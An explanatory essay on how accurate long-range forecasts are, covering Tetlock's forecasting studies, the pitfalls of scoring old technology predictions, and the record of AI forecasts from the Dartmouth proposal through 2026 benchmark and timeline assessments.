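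Muehlhauser reproduces a chart from one of the project's unpublished reports. It shows how well forecasts separated events that happened from events that did not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary volunteers were roughly at chance, while superforecasters were well above chance and about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Just before the close, both groups were nearly always right. Tetlock estimated that superforecasters could forecast about as well 400 days ahead as ordinary volunteers could 80 days ahead.

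Muehlhauser thinks these results are at least compatible with accuracy falling fairly slowly at longer ranges. But the chart covers only about a year, and most of the project's forecasts were for one to six months ahead.

Forecasts become more accurate near a question's closing date partly because less time remains for things to change. Suppose a president has a 4% chance of leaving office in any month, and the question is whether it will happen by the end of the year. In January the best possible forecast is 39%, with an expected squared error of about 0.24. On 1 December, if the president is still in office, the best forecast is 4% and the expected squared error is 0.04. The error falls because only one month remains, even though the forecaster is no better at predicting when a president will leave office.

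### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

Tetlock had also collected much longer forecasts in 1988 and 1997, and by 2022 he could check them. He had chosen subjects that change occasionally but slowly, since nobody could expect to name the US president 25 years ahead. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes.

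Tetlock and colleagues counted someone as a specialist if the subject was a large part of their professional work. In 1997 they used a stricter test, which required specialists to have written about the subject. There were 15 nuclear specialists over the two years and nine border specialists. The next table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The last column in each group shows the score for a rule that gives every case the actual frequency of such changes as its probability. The rule is harder to beat than it looks because no forecaster could have known that frequency in advance.

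| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: rule | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Error grew as forecasters looked further ahead on both nuclear proliferation and border changes, but about two and a half times as fast for borders. Nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear within 25 years and 9% to those that did not, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. When specialists gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists, so they weren't simply predicting proliferation more often. On borders, specialists gave a probability of 37% to the changes that happened within 25 years,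 slightly less than the 41% from non-specialists.

Nuclear specialists' raw accuracy fell as they looked further ahead, but their advantage over the rule grew. At five years they only matched it, because just one of the 42 nuclear forecasts had come true and a rule that predicts almost no events is hard to beat when so few occur. At 25 years, their error was half the rule's. On borders, the advantage shrank from about a third at five and ten years to roughly a tenth at 25.

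One forecast from 1997 is an example of the nuclear specialists' knowledge. The forecaster wrote that many states could build a bomb but strong pressures deterred most of them, and that sanctions would not overcome nationalism in South Asia and North Korea. The forecaster thought India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea tested one in 2006.

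Averaging many people's forecasts helped most when they were looking 25 years ahead. For those forecasts, a simple average did slightly better than a more complex method designed to combine different people's information. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that disagreement about events that far ahead is mostly random error, which averaging removes.

Most people also raised their probabilities too little as the period got longer. If the yearly risk stays the same, a 20% chance within five years means a 36% chance within ten and 67% within 25. People who gave a five-year chance of 10% or more usually gave longer-term chances below what a constant risk implies. Nuclear specialists came closest to the constant-risk figures.

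The study is very small. Its five nuclear successes cover only three events, because Pakistan and North Korea each count twice, once for each group of forecasters. Participants spent about a minute on each country and could only give probabilities in steps of 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say the study is mainly useful for starting a discussion about better studies.

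A single outcome can also make the forecasters who score better look more skilled than they are. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. They would have scored worse if one had broken out, and nobody can tell from the outcome whether 5% was right.

### Old forecasts about technology

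A study of AI forecasts would ideally draw on thousands of old technology forecasts with known outcomes. Muehlhauser looked for such studies in 2019 and found several, but concluded that we can learn very little from them.

Many of the old forecasts are too vague to check. One from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't define "reliable". Another was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Other forecasts are precise, but there are no good records to check them against.

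Even a clear hit or miss is hard to interpret when the forecaster gave no probability. Someone who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence but badly overconfident if they claimed 90%. Most of the studies also didn't compare the forecasters with a simple rule or an untrained group, so a high success rate may only mean that the forecasts were easy. Hardly any of the original forecasters expected anyone to check their answers, so most had little reason to try hard.

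Muehlhauser commissioned a new study to avoid some of these problems, but it introduced another by treating each forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space tracking stations would have in 1985. The study marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had them in 1972. A 1978 forecast put the share of working-age Canadian women registered as employed in 1990 at 55.2%. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close, but the study marked the forecast wrong because the share had already reached 55% in 1985.

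These examples show that a headline success rate can depend more on the scoring rule than on the forecasters' foresight, so they don't mean that the old forecasters were good. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study he commissioned.

### Forecasting websites and a statistical trap

Public forecasting websites avoid several of these problems because users give probabilities and the sites record what happened. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by niplav, analysed about 44,000 forecasts from PredictionBook and 48,000 from Metaculus. The longest reached ten years ahead on PredictionBook and nearly four on Metaculus, but three-quarters of the forecasts on each site reached less than a year ahead.

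Across all these forecasts, accuracy hardly changed with range. The correlation between range and error was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook, so longer-range forecasts on PredictionBook were very slightly more accurate. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found the same pattern on PredictionBook, with an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.162 for forecasts of less than a year and 0.140 for those of more than five years.

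People ask different questions about different periods, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the distant future is easier to predict. For example, users of a hypothetical website might answer questions about elections, which are hard, and about population, which are easy.

| | One year ahead | Five years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score on elections | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Brier score on population | 0.02 | 0.05 |
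| Share of questions about elections | 90% | 10% |
| Average over all questions | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Users' forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they look on both subjects, yet the five-year average looks much better because most five-year questions are about population, the easier subject. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. When niplav compared forecasts on the same question, the ones made closer to the outcome were generally more accurate on both sites.

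Comparing Tetlock's two projects directly would be misleading, because the volunteers' questions were harder. Ordinary volunteers did no better than chance on forecasts about a year ahead, while nuclear specialists did far better than chance on forecasts 25 years ahead. IARPA's organisers had removed questions with obvious answers from the volunteers' set. The specialists' questions included easy cases such as Sweden and Brazil.

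niplav also tried to estimate the range at which forecasts become guesswork. With one kind of curve, the answer for PredictionBook was 18 years, and with another it was less than a day. For Metaculus the two answers were 3.6 years and 75 days. Estimates that far apart are useless for choosing a cut-off, whether at five years or anywhere else.

Both sites still provide little evidence about the accuracy of long-range forecasts. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight Metaculus questions on which forecasts made five years before the outcome could be scored.

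Long forecasts on these sites may also have their own bias. Rethink Priorities found that events happened less often than users predicted, and that the gap was larger for longer forecasts. One possible cause is that users want their points soon. A question about whether something will happen by 2035 can resolve early as yes, but can't resolve as no until 2035, so impatient users have a reason to favour questions and answers that settle quickly. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) reports strong evidence that such preferences affect Metaculus forecasts, and predicts a larger distortion at long range. Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly erred in the other direction, by underestimating it.

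### What carries over to AI

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear weapons may have been easier to forecast than borders because building a bomb depends on well-understood science and engineering, while nobody has equally firm principles for predicting when a state will break up. A weapons programme also takes years and is hard to hide completely. The supply of computing power for AI is similar, so a specialist should be able to forecast it several years ahead better than an outsider can.

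Economic quantities can also be forecast far ahead, at least in a limited sense. Lunsford and West (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, found that simple statistical models were reasonably well calibrated 10 and 25 years ahead. But a well-calibrated model can still give a very wide range, and it assumes that the economy will keep varying roughly as it has in the past. Strong AI might break this assumption.

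Predicting when strong AI will arrive differs from the questions the nuclear specialists answered. In 1997 everyone knew that nuclear weapons were possible and roughly how to make them, and the uncertainty was about which countries would do it. Predicting strong AI is more like trying to date the first atomic bomb in 1930, eight years before the discovery of nuclear fission. Most forecasts of first inventions come from the old technology studies, which are the weakest evidence. Farmer and Lafond's work on technology costs is much better, but it tests a formula on existing products, not people's judgement about new ones.

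In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity, including AI. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, one aim was to find out whether short-term accuracy goes with particular views about the long term. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups had done about equally well overall. Their short-term record therefore gives little reason to prefer one group's long-range forecasts to the other's.

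## The record of AI forecasts since the 1950s

AI forecasts have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. Several founders of the field expected machines to match people within a few decades, but no machine did in that time. In the last two years, most forecasters have underestimated the pace of progress, and some milestones have arrived decades before the experts' median dates.

### What the founders expected

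The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a proposal that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wrote in 1955 for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They wanted ten people to spend two months studying how machines could use language, form abstract concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought the group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these in one summer. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) found that all of these tasks had proved much harder than the organisers expected, and that nobody had completed them 58 years later.

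The proposal would still have looked like the best estimate available in 1955, according to Armstrong and colleagues. Its organisers had built computers and had a long record of turning hard problems into simple models that worked. Computers already did calculations that had previously required skilled people, so it was natural to assume that understanding ordinary English would be easier. One warning sign was how little memory the machines had. The IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, had about nine kilobytes, so anyone who expected AI soon had to assume that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary.

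In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, write music that critics valued, and discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, 30 years late. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, which was 29 years late if that theorem counts as important. The forecast about music is too vague to score.

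I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, made a more careful forecast in 1959. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build "a really useful artificial brain" within 100 years. If so, he guessed it would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he chose 1978. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years, for a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity.

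Good's 1959 forecast has a condition, a probability and a range, which is more than most forecasts of AGI have today. The range failed because it was far too narrow for a machine that nobody knew how to build. If he had multiplied and divided his 20-year estimate by four, the range would have run from 1964 to 2039 and could still prove correct. The looser part of his forecast, which runs to 2059, could also still prove correct.

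### How common the optimism was

In an earlier study for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) read many of the original sources and concluded that accounts of the early AI hype often exaggerate it, though people often cite these forecasts as evidence that AI researchers have always promised too much. The hype was greatest between 1956 and 1973, but even the best-known quotations from that period are less clear than they look.

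The most famous forecast is Herbert Simon's statement in 1960 that machines would be capable, within 20 years, "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that Simon also expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. This only partly defends the forecast, because comparative advantage doesn't require people to be better than machines at anything, only that the machines' lead is smaller in some jobs than in others. Simon predicted that people would still have work in 1980 but that machines would be able to do it, and the second prediction was wrong.

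Another well-known quotation may be invented. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. The same article called Alan Turing "Ronald" and greatly exaggerated what a robot, Shakey, could do. But Minsky did make an optimistic forecast in 1967, when he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

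The earliest known survey shows much less agreement than the quotations suggest. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field said when they expected computers with adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years and 32% said 20 to 50 years. The largest group, 42%, correctly said more than 50 years.

Experts promised human-level AI for about 15 years, not in every decade, as is commonly believed. Most then became cautious, and after about 1973 few discussed it as something to expect soon. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow task such as configuring computer orders. The search that produced the standard collection of AI predictions found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992.

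### What Dreyfus got right

In "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a 1965 report for RAND, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the early optimism about AI. He argued that people understand ambiguous sentences by drawing on context and recognise objects through processes they aren't aware of, and that programs following explicit rules could do neither. He also described a cycle of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulties and disappointment, which he expected to continue.

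Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's report to be poor but judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues agree. They think it would still have been reasonable in 1965 to trust the Dartmouth organisers over Dreyfus, since he had no background in computing. A forecaster's credentials can therefore be a poor guide to accuracy in a new field.

Dreyfus was wrong to extend his criticism of existing methods to digital computers themselves. He wrote that "the boundary may be near", that nothing could be done directly toward building intelligent machines, and that in the long run people would have to think of non-digital machines. Today's language models run on digital chips and handle ambiguous sentences well. But they learned to do this from examples, not hand-written rules, so their success also supports his view that the rules of the 1960s would not be enough.

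Shannon, one of the Dartmouth organisers, made a better forecast. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a machine whose functions were spread over many components, so that no single transistor had an easily described job. This describes a neural network fairly well. In 1963 he called research on simulated nerve cells important but did not expect spectacular results "within the next decade or two" without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. Neural networks began to win image-recognition contests decisively in 2012, almost 50 years later.

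### The study of 95 predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to measure the whole record of AI forecasts using a collection of 257 statements about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each dated forecast to a single year. He took the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the year by which the forecaster thought AI had a 50% chance of arriving if one was given. If someone had predicted only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged.

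| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 62 | 33 |
| Human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead | 34% | 39% |
| Standard deviation of the predicted year, up to 2100 | 26 years | 27 years |

Over a third of the forecasters predicted that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away, which is soon enough to make their work seem important but too far off for anyone to hold them to it during their current job. Experts and amateurs gave similar answers, and both groups disagreed among themselves so much that differences of 50 years were common. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected the theory because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

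The study is good evidence that the experts weren't drawing on shared knowledge, because people with the same knowledge should not disagree by half a century. It cannot show that experts were as inaccurate as amateurs, because nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so no prediction could yet have come true, though some could already have failed. Predictions whose dates had not yet passed resembled the failed ones, but that is also weak evidence against them. A 2010 forecast that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away would put its arrival between 2026 and 2035, which now looks reasonable.

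Muehlhauser also objects that the collection isn't very diverse. In a later version with 65 individual forecasts, 46 came from three groups: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who assembled the collection worked for an institute co-founded by one of those futurists. People from another network might have found quite different forecasts.

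Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress through "grind", meaning hard work and money, from progress that requires a new insight. They think grind is fairly predictable but the timing of an insight is almost impossible to predict. Their example of a problem that needs insight is the Riemann hypothesis. A mathematician working with Claude proved it 14 years later. Developers had made Claude capable of this largely through grind, with more chips, data and training. The distinction is still useful, but enough grind can evidently produce a system that helps supply the insight.

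### A forecast of 2054

In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The median answer was about 2054, Todd reports. AI did so on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The proof shows that a fluid flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity in finite time, which means the equations can break down.

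The researchers' median forecast was that AI would take nearly 30 years to solve a Millennium Prize problem, but it took 21 months. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem together. They needed 88 hours, according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. Alain Connes, one of the committee of mathematicians who announced the prizes in 2000, said at the time that the problems were "totally inaccessible to computers".

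Forecasters who specialise in such questions did better, but not well. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 people gave a median of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. Their question was stricter, since it requires the AI to work independently and the solution to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted it. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

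A single surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster was badly calibrated, because unlikely events sometimes happen. Someone who had a median of 2054 and thought a solution equally likely every year would have given it about a 4% chance of arriving by September 2026. But other forecasts from the same period were also too slow.

### Todd's scoring

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with earlier forecasts. He used the answers AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public had given to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he had joined in August 2025. He also looked at statements by the heads of AI companies and at *AI 2027*.

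| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
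| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected higher scores on the two tests than most of the panel, so the typical forecast was even further off. His forecast of a six-hour task length by the end of 2026 looks about right, but his median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by then may be too high. He also expected most of the economy to carry on as normal, and so far it has.

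In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months. Murphy and colleagues observed in 2025 that nearly all of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the company leaders' warnings about superintelligence. On questions that have since been resolved, the leaders' forecasts were closer than the panel's.

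Superforecasters may have done badly because they tend to expect little change, a habit that usually helps them. In its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters failed to beat either a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly or rarely happen. Expecting little change is sensible for borders and treaties, but it would have led to very poor forecasts of FrontierMath scores.

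Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. He often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but the faster trend continued. He also underestimated how quickly low test scores can rise. If a score goes from 2% to 4%, adding two points three more times gives 10%, while doubling it three more times gives 32%. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025.

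Todd scored himself on questions he had chosen, which is a weakness. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions show how much self-assessment can matter. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned of his 1999 predictions for 2009 rated 102 out of 108 correct in one count and 127 out of 147 in another. When Armstrong and colleagues had nine volunteers judge 172 of his statements, only 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". Todd mostly marks himself down, so vanity is less of a concern.

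The timing of his review is a bigger problem because it made underestimates easier to find. He wrote in October about several forecasts for the end of December. Some could already have proved too low, but any that looked too high still had two months to come true. His clearest examples also come from mathematics and programming, where AI has improved fastest.

Other short-range forecasts turned out well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers to a survey with the results at the end of the year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For the computer tasks in OSWorld, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Even short-range forecasts for the same test can differ greatly between forecasters.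 Todd, who was more optimistic than most of his panel, expected a FrontierMath score of only 32% a year later.

### Forecasts that were too fast

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks well-known public predictions about AI. By September 2026 five of its 11 predictions had an outcome. One had come true: AI reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The other four came from prominent people in AI and were all too early:

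- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code in 2025.
- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

The site picks the "loudest" forecasts, so one success in five is not a fair measure of AI forecasts in general. The four misses also differ in size. Observer reports that the head of Anthropic's programming agent said in January 2026 that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Amodei was therefore only slightly early about his own company, but further off about others. Hospitals still employ radiologists five years after Hinton's date.

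Forecasters in recent years have often expected AI test scores to rise more slowly than they did, and expected AI to take over whole jobs or surpass people in general sooner than it has. A radiologist does much more than read scans, and a system can beat every specialist at scored tests of scan reading without being able to do the rest of the job. Forecasts of strong AI resemble the forecasts about whole jobs and general ability, which have often been too early. But this rough pattern rests on a handful of cases, and strong AI could also come from automated AI research, which nobody had when Hinton made his prediction.

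### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has checked its own scenario, *AI 2027*, more systematically than most forecasters check theirs. It compares the scenario's measurable predictions with what happened and calculates how fast events have moved relative to the scenario. In February 2026 it put the pace at about two-thirds of the predicted speed. Observer reported that the forecasters had pushed the likely arrival of AGI back to between 2029 and 2032. By August they had raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90% of the predicted speed, and in November they moved their AGI dates much closer again.

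Anyone who concluded in February that *AI 2027* had been too aggressive would have had to reconsider within nine months. The February and August figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Project dropped some older predictions and changed how it measured others. The Project also chooses its own measures, and averaging them differently gives a different speed.

The average combines predictions that were too slow with others that were too fast, though the scenario evidently got the general direction right. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion. It also showed China's government combining the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but there was no sign of that. The Project thinks its biggest mistake was in predicting how prominent AI would become among the public's concerns.

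### Correcting for past errors

Many of the recent errors were in forecasts made less than 18 months ahead. Limiting a forecast to the five years up to 2031 therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy, even if a forecast for 2045 would be less accurate.

The error in one forecast is little help in correcting another when the problems are as different as proving theorems and wiring houses. The researchers' median forecast of the wait for a solution to a Millennium-type problem was about 17 times as long as the actual wait. In the same survey, their median forecast for HLMI was 18 years, as Portfolio reported. Dividing that by 17 gives about one year, which absurdly implies that machines should have been doing every task better and more cheaply than people by early 2026.

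The direction of past errors is also an unreliable guide. Learning from Simon and Good would mean pushing today's dates back, but learning from FrontierMath would mean bringing them forward. If forecasters could tell that their dates were too late, they could move them closer now. Some people do react too slowly to evidence, as Todd did in 2025, and they should correct that, but their remaining error could still go either way.

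Past errors justify a wider range. Developments that the company leaders expected in six months took up to 18, three times as long. A forecaster who expects strong AI in five years, and allows for a factor of three in both directions, gets a range from August 2028 to December 2041.
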